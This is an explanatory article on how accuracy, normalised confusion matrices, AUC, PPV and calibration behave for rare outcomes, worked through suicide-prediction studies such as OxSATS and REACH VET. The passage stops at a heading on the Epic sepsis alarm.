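# AUC and normalised confusion matrices for judging risk predictions of rare outcomes

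## What accuracy, the confusion matrix and AUC measure

A risk prediction model uses known facts about a person, such as age, blood results or past convictions, to score the chance of an event such as sepsis, reoffending or fraud. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use these scores to decide whom to examine more closely. Evaluators mostly rely on two tools to judge how good the scores are. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the right and wrong predictions at one cut-off score. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the model ranks people across all cut-offs. Both are easy to misread when the event is rare. A model can have an accuracy of about 90 per cent and an AUC of about 0.9 even when most of the people it flags are false alarms.

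### One table for 10,000 people

Suppose a model scores 10,000 people for an event that will happen to 200 of them. The 200 are called positives, whether the event is good or bad, and the other 9,800 are called negatives. The share of positives, here 2 per cent, is the prevalence.

To act on the scores, someone picks a threshold, and the model flags everyone who scores at or above it. If the model flags 70 per cent of the positives, its sensitivity, which other fields call recall or the true positive rate, is 70 per cent. If it leaves 90 per cent of the negatives unflagged, its specificity is 90 per cent. Multiplying these rates and their complements by the numbers of positives and negatives gives the four counts in the confusion matrix.

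| | Event occurs | Event does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 true positives | 980 false positives | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 60 false negatives | 8,820 true negatives | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 people whom the model classifies correctly. Here the model is right about 140 positives and 8,820 negatives, so its accuracy is 89.6 per cent. A rule that flags nobody has a higher accuracy, 98 per cent, because it is wrong only about the 200 positives.

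Textbooks call this the accuracy paradox. Both rules classify the 8,820 true negatives correctly. Compared with flagging nobody, the model gains 140 correct calls by flagging positives and loses 980 by flagging negatives, so its accuracy is lower by (980 − 140) / 10,000, or 8.4 percentage points. A model therefore beats flagging nobody on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. That is a very high bar for a rare event, and often an unreasonable one. A doctor might order a second blood test for eight people to find the one with sepsis. Accuracy doesn't reflect that preference, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as one error each.

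When an outcome is rare, a forecaster can have high accuracy and still do no better than someone who never predicts it. In the 1880s the American meteorologist J. P. Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes. According to NOAA's *Our Stories*, he claimed an accuracy of between 95.6 and 98.6 per cent, and forecasting "no tornadoes" every time would have scored 98.2. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the episode as a landmark in the history of checking forecasts, but the problem has persisted. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017) describes a machine learning analysis with an accuracy of 0.97 on data where always predicting the more common outcome would have reached 0.98.

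Accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is common. The same essay simulates 400 people, 57 per cent of whom have the event, with both age and sex strongly affecting the risk. A model that uses age alone gets a higher accuracy than a model that uses both. Accuracy counts only whether each predicted risk falls on the correct side of the threshold, so better probabilities can leave it unchanged or even lower it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain this in terms of "properness". A measure is proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the true ones. Accuracy is proper only when the threshold is 0.5, and hardly anyone would choose a threshold that high for a rare event.

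A common fix is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model scores 80 per cent and the empty rule 50, so the model now ranks higher, but it still produces 980 false positives. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on computer-aided detection of early cancerous change in the oesophagus, warns that even balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness. A modest false positive rate still produces a prohibitive number of false alarms when nearly everyone examined is healthy.

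### Three ways of dividing the same counts

Raw counts are awkward to compare between studies, so people normalise the confusion matrix by dividing each count by one of three totals. Normalising by outcome divides by the number of actual positives or actual negatives, normalising by prediction divides by the number flagged or not flagged, and normalising by total divides by the number of people assessed. Papers and software do not always make clear which total was used.

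| Cell | Count | By outcome | By prediction | By total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 140 | 70% (sensitivity) | 12.5% (positive predictive value) | 1.4% |
| False positives | 980 | 10% (false positive rate) | 87.5% | 9.8% |
| False negatives | 60 | 30% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| True negatives | 8,820 | 90% (specificity) | 99.3% (negative predictive value) | 88.2% |

The false positive rate is 10 per cent, yet seven of every eight flags are wrong. Both figures count the same 980 false positives, but the false positive rate divides them by the 9,800 negatives, while the share of wrong flags divides them by the 1,120 people flagged. Taking a 10 per cent false positive rate to mean that nine in ten flagged people are real positives confuses the two denominators.

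The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged people who are actual positives. It is the figure that matters to someone holding a list of flagged people. Van Calster and colleagues explain that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction, whereas the two predictive values are conditional on the flag, which the doctor or caseworker already has.

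A PPV of 12.5 per cent is low, but a person picked at random has only a 2 per cent chance of being a positive, so a flag raises that chance about sixfold. The negative predictive value of 99.3 per cent is high mainly because 98 per cent of the 10,000 people are negatives. A negative prediction raises a person's chance of being a negative by only 1.3 percentage points.

Normalising by the total suits questions of workload, because it shows that 11.2 per cent of everyone assessed will need some follow-up and 9.8 per cent of everyone will get it needlessly. But Lovell, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Never mind the metrics*, point out that dividing by the total discards the numbers of positives and negatives observed, which determine how certain the result is. A study of 1,000 people with 14 true positives, 98 false positives, 6 false negatives and 882 true negatives would give exactly the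 percentages in the table above. Its sensitivity of 70 per cent would rest on only 20 people, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of 50 to 90 per cent. With 200 positives and the same sensitivity, the interval would be 64 to 76 per cent. When the outcome is rare, sensitivity is less certain than the study's total size suggests, because it is estimated only from the few people who had the outcome.

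Lovell and colleagues point out that a confusion matrix with a fixed total has three degrees of freedom, because any three cells determine the fourth. One or two numbers therefore cannot fully describe it. For example, to work out how many flags are correct from the sensitivity and false positive rate, a reader also needs the prevalence.

We can see how much this matters by keeping the model and the threshold the same and changing only the mix of people, so that 5,000 of the 10,000 are positives.

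| | 200 positives | 5,000 positives |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 140 | 3,500 |
| False positives | 980 | 500 |
| False negatives | 60 | 1,500 |
| True negatives | 8,820 | 4,500 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 98.0% | 50.0% |

The rates normalised by outcome do not change, but PPV rises from one in eight to seven in eight. Accuracy falls by almost ten percentage points, even though the model was less accurate than the empty rule before and is now 30 points more accurate.

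The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the flag, the odds of being positive are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 70/10 = 7. The result is 7 to 49, or one right flag for every seven wrong ones. In the balanced group the starting odds are 1 to 1, so a flag raises them to 7 to 1. The factor of 7 is the same in both groups, and the results differ only because the starting odds do. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated case with a much stronger classifier. At one fixed pair of sensitivity and false positive rate, PPV was 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives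 and 0.39 with one for every 99.

This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. That is exactly true if the new group contains more positives of the same kind. But a hospital with more cases often has sicker cases too, which changes both rates.

### From a ranking to a curve

A confusion matrix describes a model's predictions at one threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model flag more people, which raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The name comes from radar engineers of the Second World War, who used the curve to study how well a receiver separated enemy objects from noise.

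For example, to draw the curve for ten people, four of them positives, we first rank them by score. We start with the threshold above the highest score, so the model flags nobody and both rates are zero. We then lower the threshold past one person at a time.

| Threshold lowered to | Outcome of the person added | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Positive | 1/4 | 0/6 |
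| 0.85 | Positive | 2/4 | 0/6 |
| 0.77 | Negative | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.64 | Positive | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.58 | Negative | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.43 | Negative | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.35 | Negative | 3/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.28 | Positive | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.15 | Negative | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 0.06 | Negative | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal. Each positive moves it up by a quarter and each negative moves it right by a sixth, forming a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect ranking would reach the top before moving right, and the area under the curve would be 1. Scores unrelated to the outcome would roughly follow the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

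The area under this staircase is made up of six columns, one for each negative. Each column is 1/6 wide and as tall as the sensitivity at that step: 2/4, then 3/4 three times, then 4/4 twice. The heights add up to 4.75, so the area is 4.75/6, or about 0.79.

The AUC is also the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The two top-ranked positives each score higher than all six negatives, the positive at 0.64 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.28 scores higher than two. That makes 19 of the 24 pairs, which is again 0.79.

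Each negative has a column under the ROC curve, and the column's height is the share of positives ranked above that negative. Adding up the columns is therefore the same as counting the correctly ordered pairs of a positive and a negative. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (2020) shows this as a grid with positives along one side and negatives along the other, where each cell marks whether that pair is in the right order. The ROC curve is the border between the correctly ordered pairs and the incorrectly ordered ones.

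AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Medical papers often call this probability the c statistic. Hanley and McNeil (1982) introduced radiologists to this interpretation in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, and stressed that the equality holds however the scores are distributed. In their example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 51 with disease and 58 without, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each patient with disease with each patient without it gives 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the patient with disease as more abnormal in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.893.

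### What an AUC of 0.90 amounts to

The model with 10,000 people so far has only one threshold, which gives one point on its ROC curve, at a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a sensitivity of 70 per cent. Calculating an AUC requires an assumption about the rest of the curve. A standard assumption is that the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal spread and a higher mean for the positives.

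Under that assumption, a false positive rate of 10 per cent puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average negative, and a sensitivity of 70 per cent puts it 0.52 standard deviations below the average positive. The two averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart. A random positive's score minus a random negative's score is also normally distributed, with a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is above zero is the standard normal cumulative probability at 1.81/√2 = 1.28, which is 0.90.

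An AUC of 0.90 is excellent by the usual conventions, yet seven in eight of the same model's flags are wrong. The pairwise definition of AUC explains how both can be true. The 200 positives and 9,800 negatives form 1.96 million pairs, and the model orders about 1.76 million of them correctly. In the remaining 10 per cent or so, the negative ranks above the positive, so a positive has on average nearly 1,000 negatives ranked above it, about five times the number of positives in the whole group. Low-scoring positives raise that average, but under the normal model even the median positive has about 3.5 per cent of the negatives above it, or some 350 people.

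This calculation depends on the normal assumption. Without it, we know only that the ROC curve passes through this point and never slopes downwards. The area under such a curve could be anywhere between 0.63 (no positives caught until the false positive rate reaches 10 per cent, and none beyond the first 70 per cent after that) and 0.97 (70 per cent caught at once, and all the rest just past that point). Both extremes are artificial, but the range is wide. Without further assumptions, neither the AUC nor the operating point can be calculated from the other.

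Sampling error matters too. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC of size A estimated from P positives and N negatives:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives. If A is the AUC, Q₁ can be approximated by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.90 with 200 positives among 10,000 people, the standard error is about 0.015 and the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.87 to 0.93. With 5,000 positives, the standard error would be 0.003.

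### What follows from the definition

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and most misunderstandings of it come from forgetting this.

The AUC does not depend on prevalence. If we replace each negative in the ranking of ten people with ten copies that have the same score, 190 of the resulting 240 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is still 0.79. At the threshold of 0.64, however, the model now flags three positives and ten negatives instead of three positives and one negative, so PPV falls from 75 per cent to 23 per cent. Richardson and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence on AUC at a larger scale, with three simulated classifiers, 10,000 cases each time, and positives making up 1, 10 or 50 per cent. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median AUC of each classifier was the same at every prevalence.

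*A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* resampled its test data so that between 1 and 20 per cent of the simulated firms were positives. The AUC of its better model stayed near 0.971 throughout, while the PPV among the top-scoring fifth of firms rose from 0.049 to 0.810. Part of that rise is arithmetic. If 1 per cent of firms are positives and the tax office checks 20 per cent, at most one in twenty checks can succeed, so 0.049 is almost the best possible result. The model had put nearly every positive in the top fifth, yet 95 per cent of the checks would still have found nothing. In suicide prediction, where the event is rarer still, the same arithmetic limits PPV even more.

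AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold either. It is the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent, weighted equally. Half the weight therefore falls on thresholds at which the model would flag more than 4,900 of the 9,800 negatives, and few hospitals or agencies would use such thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the related criticism that AUC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences that the user cannot choose. The model's own scores determine which prevalences are included and how much weight each one gets.

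Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, the event occurs for about one in ten of the people to whom it assigns a risk of 10 per cent. AUC does not measure calibration. Dividing every score by 100 keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian tumours, where after this division even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The division would make no difference to an agency that always takes the 500 highest scores, but it would badly mislead anyone who reads the score as a probability or compares it with a fixed threshold.

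A model can also be calibrated but unable to rank people by risk. If it gives all 10,000 people a predicted risk of 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of them are positives, its predictions are calibrated. But every pair of a positive and a negative is tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and the scores can't be used to choose among people.

Balancing the training data can harm calibration. When an outcome is rare, developers often duplicate positives, discard negatives or generate artificial positives until positives and negatives are equally common. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. AUC typically fell by only 0.002 to 0.01, but calibration mostly got worse. One model for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 per cent of participants had, had an AUC of 0.83 with or without duplicated positives. With duplication,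 its calibration intercept, which is 0 when predicted risks are right on average and negative when they are too high, fell from −0.20 to −3.27.

On the log-odds scale, −3.27 means that the model overstates the odds of diabetes by a factor of about 26. A person with a true risk of 4 per cent would get a prediction of around 50 per cent. This is roughly the expected error, because balancing the training data had multiplied the ratio of positives to negatives by 24. The AUC results had one clear exception, low blood sugar in intensive care, where discarding negatives raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the average squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118, so even there someone looking only at the AUC would have picked the model with the worse probabilities.

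AUC contains no information about the cost of errors. Hanley and McNeil wrote in 1982 that the area describes only the potential to discriminate, and they thought it important to keep this separate from the real mix of patients and the relative costs of the two kinds of error. Andersen and colleagues say that AUC can be misleading when events are rare, since a high value can go with a very low PPV. Van Calster and colleagues reject this kind of criticism because AUC was never meant to reflect costs, but they also hold that no value of AUC is high enough to label a model useful. They all agree on what AUC measures and disagree only about what readers take it to mean.

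In the example, the model has an AUC of 0.90 and wrongly flags seven people for each positive it finds. The AUC is the same whatever a flag leads to, but whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the consequences. Many doctors would readily accept it if a flag led to a repeat blood test. If a flag leads to a fraud investigation and a stopped benefit payment, the seven people wrongly flagged have a serious grievance.

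## Suicide prediction, where a high AUC comes with few correct flags

In almost every group that doctors assess, suicide is rarer than the outcome in the worked example, which had a prevalence of 2 per cent. In a prospective study from 1983, the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny was wrong about 96.3 per cent of the people he predicted to be at high risk, and he had rated most of those who did die by suicide as low-risk. According to *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), every prospective study since has found something similar. Machine learning on large collections of health records was expected to predict suicide better, and it often seems to when judged by AUC.

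### Fifty-three studies of machine learning

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that predicted suicide, self-harm treated in hospital, or either of the two. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 events. The team included only studies from which they could extract all four cells of the confusion matrix. When a study gave several thresholds, they used the one at the 95th percentile of risk, which flags the top 5 per cent. When it gave several follow-up periods, they used the longest, which raises the PPV.

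Thirty-six of the studies used a cohort design, in which researchers count how many people in a group have the event. The other 17 used a case-control design, in which researchers pick people who had the event and a comparison group who did not. The team pooled the two designs separately. They calculated every PPV using the prevalence in the cohort studies, which was 0.7 per cent for suicide, 2.1 per cent for self-harm and 1.6 per cent for the combined outcome.

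| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

About five in six flags for self-harm are wrong in both study designs, even though AUCs of 0.80 and 0.93 are conventionally considered good and excellent. In the cohort studies, the models also miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves. For suicide, the pooled AUC is not high, and 94 per cent of flags are wrong.

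Individual studies vary a lot around these averages. A 2018 American model by Simon and colleagues used 3.6 million records to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. It had a sensitivity of 48 per cent, a specificity of 96 per cent and a PPV of 0.3 per cent, or roughly one correct flag in 300. By contrast, a 2015 model of self-harm among American veterans of the Gulf War had a PPV of 60 per cent. Its specificity was 99.5 per cent, so it flagged very few people, and it missed 73 per cent of the positives.

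The evidence is not of high quality, as Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias. The negative predictive values they give for self-harm, 90 and 96 per cent, also look like a mistake. At a prevalence of 2.1 per cent, calling everybody negative would be right 97.9 per cent of the time, and any model better than chance must have a negative predictive value higher than that. The positive predictive values do follow from the stated rates.

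### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

In the worked example, a flag multiplied the odds of being a positive by 7. That factor is the positive likelihood ratio, defined as sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. To see why it multiplies the odds, take N people, of whom a share p are positives. The model flags N × p × sensitivity positives and N × (1 − p) × false positive rate negatives. Dividing the first number by the second gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

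odds after a flag = p/(1 − p) × sensitivity/(false positive rate).

To turn the resulting odds back into a PPV, divide them by one plus themselves.

Spittal and colleagues found pooled ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They then asked how a model with a given ratio would perform in populations with different one-year risks. The calculation for a ratio of 10 follows.

| Event within a year | Prevalence | Odds before flag | Odds after flag | PPV |
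|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after hospital care for self-harm | 2% | 1 to 49 | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm, after hospital care for self-harm | 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 66% |

When an event is very rare, a positive likelihood ratio of 10 makes the risk about ten times larger but still very low. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate the ratios needed to reach higher risks. Raising a risk of 1 per cent to 10, 25 or 50 per cent takes ratios of 11, 33 and 99. A model with the pooled sensitivity for suicide, 45 per cent, would reach a ratio of 99 only if it wrongly flagged no more than one negative in 220.

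The 66 per cent in the last row is probably too high, because a model is unlikely to keep its ratio of 10 among people who have all just harmed themselves. Past self-harm helps distinguish high-risk people from everyone else, but not within a group where everyone has harmed themselves. Two models in the review predicted later death by suicide among people who had already attempted suicide or come to hospital after self-harm. Their ratios were 1.8 and 4.1.

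The one-year window also raises the PPV. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know about the next few days or weeks, when far fewer events occur. Spittal and colleagues give the example of self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, where the risk is 6.5 per cent over a year but 2.1 per cent over four weeks. Over four weeks, even a ratio of 20 gives a PPV of only 30 per cent.

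*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* shows the same effect in real data. When the model flagged the top 5 per cent of patients, its PPV was 1.6 per cent for suicide within 180 days, 0.4 per cent within 30 days and 0.2 per cent within seven. Sensitivity stayed between 34 and 45 per cent across the windows tested, so PPV fell mainly because there were fewer deaths in the shorter windows.

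### How a sample of half cases inflates PPV

In a case-control study, the researcher sets the prevalence. With 300 cases and 300 controls, the odds before any flag are 1 to 1, so a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a PPV of 10/11, or 91 per cent. This PPV applies to a population in which half of all people harm themselves.

The table below lists four studies from the review, with the PPV each would have at the worked example's prevalence of 2 per cent.

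| Study | People or records | Share positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV in sample | PPV at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon 2018, cohort | 3,596,725 | under 0.1% | 48% | 96% | 11.0 | 0.3% | 18% |
| Edgcomb 2023, case-control | 600 | 47% | 86% | 92% | 10.4 | 90% | 18% |
| Obeid 2020, case-control | 342 | 51% | 70% | 89% | 6.1 | 86% | 11% |
| Cansel 2023, case-control | 218 | 45% | 78% | 88% | 6.2 | 84% | 11% |

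A flag from the Simon model is slightly more informative than one from the Edgcomb model, yet the PPVs in the two samples differ 300-fold, almost entirely because of how the researchers assembled their samples.

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of cases and controls, so readers can't detect the problem from them. Someone who sees a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent next to a PPV of 90 per cent has no obvious reason to distrust the PPV.

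Sensitivity and specificity can also be inflated when the controls are too easy to distinguish from the cases. Cansel and colleagues compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy controls. Distinguishing these groups is easier than identifying at-risk patients among other distressed people in a waiting room. In the pooled results for self-harm, sensitivity was 82 per cent in case-control studies and 46 per cent in cohort studies, at fairly similar specificity. Putting the right prevalence into Bayes' rule corrects the PPV for the number of controls, but not for this inflation.

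Averages across such studies do not describe any actual population. Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange (2024), in *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, reviewed 104 studies of suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. The mean AUC was 0.81, which they label good, and the mean PPV was 41 per cent, with a range from 2 to 100. A hospital that relied on that average would expect two in five flags for suicide to be correct, but far fewer would be.

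### OxSATS in Sweden and England

The Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS) is one of the more careful models. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues built it from Swedish national registers and described it in *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* (2023). It uses 11 factors, including age, sex, recent psychiatric disorder and earlier self-harm, to estimate the chance that someone treated for self-harm will die by suicide within 6 or 12 months.

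The team developed the model on 37,523 people and tested it on 15,649 from other parts of Sweden, 178 of whom died by suicide within 12 months. The c-index, a version of AUC that accounts for when events happen, was 0.77. The team had planned to call a predicted risk of 5 per cent or more "higher risk", but most people's predictions were well below that. They also tried lower thresholds and came to prefer 1 per cent, which gave a sensitivity of 82 per cent and a specificity of 54 per cent. With the counts above, these rates give the confusion matrix, apart from small rounding errors.

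| | Suicide within 12 months | No suicide within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 146 | 7,117 | 7,263 |
| Not flagged | 32 | 8,354 | 8,386 |
| Total | 178 | 15,471 | 15,649 |

The PPV is 146/7,263, or 2.0 per cent, with 49 false positives for each true positive. The likelihood ratio is 82/46, or about 1.8. A flag therefore raises a person's estimated risk from 1.1 per cent to 2.0 per cent, and not being flagged lowers it to 0.4 per cent.

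Only 18 per cent of the people who died were below the threshold, which Fazel and colleagues call a considerable advance because other models typically miss more than half. Much of that advance comes from the choice of threshold. OxSATS flags 46 per cent of people at this threshold, and flagging the same share at random would catch 46 per cent of the deaths on average. Most of the other models flag far fewer people.

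But even a well-calibrated model can have a low PPV, because its PPV equals the average predicted risk of the people it flags. If OxSATS gives a group of patients an average risk of 2 per cent and 2 per cent of them die, its predictions for that group were right. The 7,117 people count as "false positives" only when someone treats a small probability as a prediction of suicide. Fazel and colleagues accept that the PPV is low and recommend that doctors look at the probability itself.

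That advice depends on the probabilities being accurate where doctors use them. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) tested OxSATS on 16,130 people who came to an Oxford hospital after self-harm between 2000 and 2018, of whom 106 died by suicide within a year. The c-index was 0.73 (95 per cent interval 0.68 to 0.79), so the model still ranked people by risk fairly well in a new country.

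The predicted probabilities, however, were too high. Observed deaths were only 57 per cent of the number the model predicted, which implies about 186 predicted deaths. Suicide was less common in the Oxford data, and the hospital's records lacked one of the 11 predictors, recent psychiatric medication.

The team then rescaled the predictions, after which predicted and observed deaths matched, but this was almost guaranteed because they fitted the correction to the same patients. Rescaling does not affect the c-index, but it changes which patients fall above 1 per cent, and Lagerberg and colleagues warn that the old cut-offs no longer directly apply. If a new threshold reproduced the Swedish sensitivity and specificity, the lower death rate alone would lower the PPV to about 1.2 per cent.

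### Why two reviews disagree

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate to screen records for people who need a closer look or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They find that the algorithms meet one of 12 principles for a sound screening programme and partly meet another. They would prefer hospitals to give every patient who has self-harmed an assessment of needs, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and aftercare that trials have shown to work.

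A month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite verdict in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models, including ordinary regressions and machine learning, and 29 external validations, which test a model on people from outside its development data. The median AUC in those validations was 0.81, similar to that of models in heart and lung medicine. Five models ranked people well and were adequately calibrated. One was OxMIS, which predicts suicide among people with severe mental illness, and the other four came from Simon and colleagues. The researchers end by calling blanket criticism of such models' predictive performance "not evidence-based".

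Little evidence supports that optimism. Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on other data, and only nine of the 29 validations checked calibration. The reviewers rated every development study and 27 of the 29 validations at high risk of bias. Both exceptions were validations of OxMIS, and Seena Fazel, the review's senior author, helped to develop both that model and OxSATS. The five models may still be good, but independent teams should test them before anyone relies on them.

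The two reviews hardly conflict on the facts. The Simon model for suicide after a mental health visit is one of the five that Seyedsalehi and colleagues commend, and it has a PPV of 0.3 per cent in the review by Spittal and colleagues. It ranks people well, and its probabilities are roughly right except at the very top of the scale, where they are two to four times too high. Almost all of its flags are wrong, and the reviewers disagree about whether that matters.

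Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low PPV may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits, such as preventing non-fatal self-harm. PPV depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the doctor will do next. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, similarly argue for judging models by net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives according to the consequences of each.

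Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study of American primary care to show how low an acceptable PPV could be. At a specificity of 95 per cent, safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if 0.07 per cent of flagged people, or about one in 1,400, would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent. By that standard, even the Simon model's PPV of 0.3 per cent might be enough. The argument seems right if the response is both harmless and effective, but that has to be checked against what flags lead to in practice.

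### What a flag leads to

The mildest response is a phone call or a review of someone's care. The US Veterans Health Administration has done this on a large scale since 2017 through its REACH VET programme. The programme's model scores every patient each month for the risk of suicide in the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1 per cent. A coordinator then contacts the patient's clinician, who reconsiders the treatment plan and gets in touch with the patient.

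In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025), Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk recalculated the model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of 6.3 million patients, including 3.4 of the 179 who died by suicide that month. The PPV was 0.05 per cent, and 98 per cent of the deaths were among patients without a flag. Even a perfect model that flagged 6,276 patients would have had a PPV below 3 per cent, because only 179 patients died by suicide. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, the PPV rose to 5.2 per cent.

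The programme does seem to help some patients. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 people from before and after it began. They found more completed appointments, more new safety plans and about 5 per cent fewer recorded suicide attempts, but no fall in suicides. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and again found no association with suicide deaths. This is weak evidence of no effect, because they estimate that detecting a 10 per cent difference would take about 1.4 million patients. Still, a programme that reaches 2 per cent of the people who will die by suicide in a given month can prevent at most 2 per cent of that month's suicides.

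A response this cheap may not need a model to decide who gets it. If a safety plan is harmless and worthwhile for the 7,263 people whom OxSATS flags, it is probably worthwhile for the other 8,386 as well, 32 of whom died. Offering it to everyone is close to what Spittal and colleagues recommend for patients who have self-harmed. This objection to using a model applies less to REACH VET, because a health system with millions of patients can't phone all of them every month.

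The case for prediction is strongest when an intervention is useful but scarce. Fazel and colleagues point out that most health systems can't offer 8 to 12 sessions of individual therapy to everyone who self-harms. Giving therapy to the whole Swedish validation sample would mean treating 88 people for each one who would die by suicide within the year. Treating only the people OxSATS flags would lower that number to 50, and the other 49 may well benefit from the therapy. But the reduction is modest, and it requires withholding therapy from the people who aren't flagged, among whom nearly a fifth of the deaths occur.

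The argument that false flags do little harm fails when a flag leads to coercion. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* rules out relying on such models for involuntary psychiatric holds, because the PPV is low and the hold can do harm. It also mentions "wellness" checks by police, which may be more dangerous for some groups than for others. Fazel and colleagues likewise say that a high score should not have harmful consequences and that hospitals should not use it simplistically to decide on admission. The score cannot prevent such uses, and Spittal and colleagues list psychiatric admission and close observation by nurses among the classic responses to a high-risk label.

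Not flagging a patient also has consequences. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, interviewed 15 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, whose guidance in England advises against structured tools for predicting suicide. All 15 wanted OxSATS only as an addition to their own judgement, and psychiatrists in particular stressed that a low score does not mean a low need for care. But emergency staff thought it could help decide who gets a mental health review first, and some participants thought it could screen out lower-risk patients. A patient who is wrongly screened out misses an assessment, and PPV does not reflect that error because it is calculated only from flagged patients.

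## The Epic sepsis alarm and the several AUCs of one model

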